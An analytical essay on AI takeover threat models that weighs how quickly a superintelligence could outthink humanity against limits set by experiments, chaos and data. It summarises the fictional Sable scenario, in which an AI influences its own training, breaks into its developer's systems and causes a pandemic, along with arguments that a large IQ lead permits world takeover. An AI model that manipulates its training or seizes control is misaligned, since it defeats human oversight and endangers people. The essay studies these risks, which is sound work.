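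MIRI doesn't have much evidence for the figure of 10,000. It points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire. But the speed of thought depends just as much on how many switches a thought takes, and nobody knows how to compare transistors with neurons on that measure. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed is closer to how fast today's models write.

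Yudkowsky and Soares use smaller numbers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. The makers of a video based on the book quote them in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable runs on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. It thinks in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and each chip produces 100 of them a second:

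100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds = 1.15 trillion vectors

Suppose each vector is worth one English word, and a person thinks 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day. That person would need about 16,400 years to think as much as Sable does in one night. The book's figure of fourteen thousand years is correct for exactly one trillion vectors. Each chip is then 30 times as fast as a person, so Sable's night equals one waking day for six million people. In working years of 2,000 hours, that is 48,000 person-years, or about a quarter of the Manhattan Project. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a vector might hold more meaning than a word. If it held as much as ten words, all these figures would be ten times as high.

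Sable doesn't defeat humanity with its 16,400 years of thinking, so that figure is not an estimate of what the whole catastrophe would take. Sable spends part of the night working out how to influence its own training. Later it has to break into its developer's systems and build a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and the story goes on to a global pandemic.

The book also assumes that Sable's chips share memories and what they learn, so they work almost as one mind. AI in Context instead assumed many separate copies, because today's systems work that way. If the copies' output grew only with the square root of their number, the night's work would equal about 37 years of one mind's thinking instead of 16,400.

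### A lead of 100 IQ points

Greater intelligence could also save time by making problems take less thinking. The LessWrong contributor who proposed 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in computing power thinks that a side with a lead of about 100 points would win any contest in which it can choose the terrain. On this view, an AI with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world if its goals were wrong.

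The argument follows from the contributor's estimate that an extra 50 points typically raises the chance of solving a problem from 10% to 90%. If a problem's difficulty is halfway between the abilities of two minds 100 points apart, the stronger mind has a 98.8% chance of solving it and the weaker one has a 1.2% chance. A side that can turn a conflict into a series of such problems will nearly always win.

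The same curves imply how much extra labour a weaker mind would need to match a stronger one. To reach a 98.8% chance of solving the problem, the weaker mind would need about 350 independent attempts. On a harder problem, which the stronger mind solves half the time, the weaker one would need about 4,500 attempts to have a 50% chance. With a 200-point gap between them, it would need about 30 million. So even if a task would take humans many years of labour, that would give little protection against a much cleverer mind.

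However, the curves come from people answering test questions, and nobody knows whether the curves hold far above the human range. An IQ of 250 is also only about 55 points above the highest IQ that a living person might have, and that person could get help from other AIs. An AI would need an IQ of about 295 to be 100 points ahead of everyone.

The AI's starting position also matters a great deal. On these assumptions, a 100-point lead is worth about 1,500 Elo points. Starting without a knight lowered the chess program Komodo's performance by nearly 1,300 Elo points, so even this lead would barely make up for one missing piece. But an AI that already ran companies might start with no handicap.

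### Thinking cannot replace every experiment

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly criticizes the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism". As an example, he quotes an essay from Yudkowsky's institute that says even humans could probably overcome the obstacles to advanced nanotechnology if they had hundreds of years to think. He imagines an AI becoming smarter than people one day in 2045 and predicts that not much will happen the next day.

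Kelly argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting them takes months or years, since cells grow at their own pace. Even if physicists were 1,000 times as clever, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell at high speed, but somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells. He accepts that AI will speed up science, but not that it will make discoveries instant.

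Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is a good test of this, because he allows the AI almost no data. In a 2023 post, the blogger and computational physicist titotal argues that no mind could deduce even Newton's theory of gravity from three frames. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two falling apples don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds it would move each apple by roughly a millionth of a millimetre. (The post gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip, but the argument still holds.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard.

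The physicist Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, using a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. More video of falling apples wouldn't replace this equipment. As titotal points out, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Evidence for general relativity would be even harder to find in such video, because the theory's best early support was a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in the orbit of Mercury.

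Yudkowsky has a partial defence, since he says only that the AI would consider general relativity, perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. A mind that knew enough mathematics might well include the theory on a long list of hypotheses. But it couldn't use the theory to build anything until it knew which one was true. The post illustrates this with pictures of an apple and some grass that turn out to be computer graphics, made by software that contains no law of gravity.

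None of this is very reassuring about a real AI, as titotal acknowledges. It would start with the results of centuries of experiments, including Cavendish's, and would need new experiments only for what people haven't already found out.

One such thing is how to build the tiny machines that appear in many of Yudkowsky's scenarios. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) examined one proposed method, assembling diamond-like structures a few atoms at a time. The study reviews the progress of the research, the technical obstacles, and how much machine learning might speed it up, and concludes that an AI would be unlikely to develop the technology in a short time. titotal works on simulations at this scale and consulted an experimental physicist, but doesn't claim to be an expert on this technique. In the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal adds that the study concerns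 only one proposed weapon and doesn't debunk AI risk as a whole.

The need for experiments protects people from some attacks much better than from others. An AI would have to build prototypes and see how they fail to invent a new kind of machine, but it can try a way of breaking into a computer and see the result within seconds, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Fraud and persuasion also give fairly quick feedback. Kelly's examples are about biology and physics, so they provide little evidence about an AI that takes control with existing technology.

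### Things that nobody can predict

An AI would be unable to solve some problems even if it knew all the relevant laws. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos would limit what a mind bound by the laws of physics could predict, even with unlimited intelligence and computing power. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in how it starts grow quickly into large ones.

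Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, gives an example that is easy to calculate. Whenever the ball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold:

uncertainty after n bounces = initial uncertainty × 5^n

Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 244 million. Someone who initially knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom will be wrong by as much as the width of a bumper after twelve bounces. Someone who knows it only to within a tenth of a millimetre will be that wrong after between three and four. Measuring a million times as precisely therefore extends the forecast by fewer than nine bounces. Once the calculation is exact, thinking for longer doesn't extend it any further.

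According to AI Impacts, where Heninger did this work, skill at such predictions has a low ceiling. If people, perhaps with help from narrow AI systems, were already near the ceiling in many of the skills that matter in a conflict, a superintelligence wouldn't have much of an advantage over them.

Few people on either side dispute the mathematics of chaos. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that nobody can predict the weather more than about two weeks ahead, but argues that an AI could outsmart humanity anyway. One reason is that controlling a system doesn't always require predicting it far in advance. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path twelve bounces ahead, but can use the flippers whenever the ball comes back.

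The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in a discussion among readers of the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that fast reactions, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. In a fusion reactor, for example, the hot gas is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but simple control systems hold it in place because they react very quickly. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* writes that the better you can control outcomes, the less you need accurate long-range forecasts.

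This is a good answer for an AI that already has sensors and machines in the right places. The reactor's control system works because engineers have surrounded the gas with magnets. An AI with no access to power stations or armies can't correct their behaviour from moment to moment, so it would have to rely more on prediction. Chaos therefore makes long secret plans risky, but it does little to stop an AI that people have put in charge of them.

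### How much of the waiting could better planning remove?

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the point about experiments in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the book's online supplement. They agree that a civilisation thinking a thousand times as fast as ours might not produce technology a thousand times as fast. In their example, a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to 72 minutes, making the whole trip only two and a half times as fast.

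The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Here w is the share of a project's original time spent waiting for the physical world, and s is how much faster the thinking becomes.

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking is 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 909 |

If a tenth of the time is spent waiting, making the thinking another hundred times as fast hardly helps. A sceptic could argue better from this table than from a large number of intelligence-years, because a bigger fleet can supply more intelligence-years but can't make cells divide sooner.

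Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever mind would spend less time waiting for experiments. Sometimes the answer is in existing data. An AI could also look for a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It could learn from simulations, as some robots already do, or build equipment that runs experiments faster. It could sometimes skip a test by designing a device that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers did this with early GPS satellites, which could set their clocks with or without Einstein's corrections.

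People plan more carefully when tests are slow or expensive. Programmers try things constantly because a failed attempt wastes little time or money, while the designers of space probes plan for years because they may get only one launch. To a mind that thinks thousands of times as fast as we do, every experiment would seem as slow as a space mission, so it would plan each one with similar care.

The historical examples in the supplement are less persuasive. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, but saving 13% of the time is hardly evidence for a thousandfold speed-up. The fall in the cost of reading a human genome is better evidence. It went from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000, but this took two decades and a great many experiments.

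Yudkowsky and Soares also say that eight years passed before general relativity was tested on new data, and that careful thinkers didn't need to wait because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. (The theory was finished in 1915 and tested less than four years later. The eight-year figure fits an early version from 1911, which predicted only half the right bending of starlight.) Einstein could rely on existing data about Mercury only because astronomers had spent centuries collecting them. If nobody has studied a question, there may be no data to reinterpret.

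Amodei expects much larger gains than Kelly does, but smaller ones than MIRI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed, and cells and machines take time to respond.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws and habits slow things down, and people may refuse to cooperate.
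- Physical laws make some things impossible.

He thinks that intelligence will gradually find ways around several of these limits, for example by designing experiments that need less time. He estimates that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the normal pace, even though he imagines millions of minds that think much faster than people. In the table, a tenfold speed-up corresponds to a project in which about a tenth of the time is unavoidable waiting.

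Two centuries of progress would take a week at MIRI's 10,000-fold speed, if nothing else held it back, and twenty years at Amodei's rate. MIRI and Amodei therefore disagree by up to a factor of 1,000 about how much warning people would get, mostly because they disagree about how fast laboratories and factories could work. MIRI doesn't expect the full 10,000-fold rate, but it does expect small machines or engineered microorganisms to run experiments far faster than equipment built for people. That is possible, but somebody would first have to develop those machines or microorganisms with today's slower equipment.

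### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested how much an AI's knowledge helps when people have to do the physical work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups then attempted tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses.

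The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the group with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). These results show no sign that AI helped, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant.

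The results for the separate tasks are slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Across all five tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range is 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have had no effect or made success less likely.

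The trial supports Kelly's view that knowing how to do something isn't the same as being able to do it. Language models were already doing well on written biology tests in 2025, yet most novices who used them still failed at the laboratory work. The trial is only weak evidence about a superintelligence, though. Its models were from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with newer ones. An AI that needed laboratory work done could also pay professionals who already have the skills.

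### Estimating how much sooner a technology would arrive

The sceptic's question could have a useful answer if researchers asked it about one technology at a time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes a procedure with three steps:

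1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what AI is available, including how many workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these workers would need, or what resources they would use.

Suppose the technology is a new rocket engine that takes 20,000 expert-years of design and 40 tests, each of which takes three months and depends on the result of the one before. A million copies running at ten times human speed would finish the design work in under a day if it could be divided perfectly among them, but the tests would take ten years. Running ten times as many copies would save less than a day, because testing takes up nearly all of the time. If better simulations reduced the number of tests to eight, the project would take two years, and if faster factories also cut each test to a week, it would take about two months.

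Epoch AI knows of only one public estimate like the one it has in mind. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot workers could build, and found that its capacity could double in a matter of weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year.

Other researchers have usually asked different questions. Economists estimate how much AI would increase economic output, but these estimates are little help in predicting when a particular machine will exist. Some writers compare factories with living things, such as fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, but nobody knows whether the comparison holds. A third group designs future technologies in detail, including probes that could copy themselves and spread between stars. These designs come closest to Epoch's proposal, but they don't specify an AI workforce.

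Epoch AI responds to the objection that the future is too uncertain for such estimates by citing predictions that succeeded. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around most of the world about 19 years before the technology existed. Epoch admits that it picked these cases because they worked, and that the record might look much worse if all the failures were included. Both men also showed that something was possible, which is easier than predicting how long it would take.

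Others object that nobody can model a mind far cleverer than their own. Epoch suggests first considering a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts. If they could build a technology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence still might, but the exercise would show which extra abilities it would need.

Few estimates exist for a superweapon, partly because a convincing estimate would have to list the steps, the equipment and the hardest problems, and publishing it would give an attacker part of a plan.
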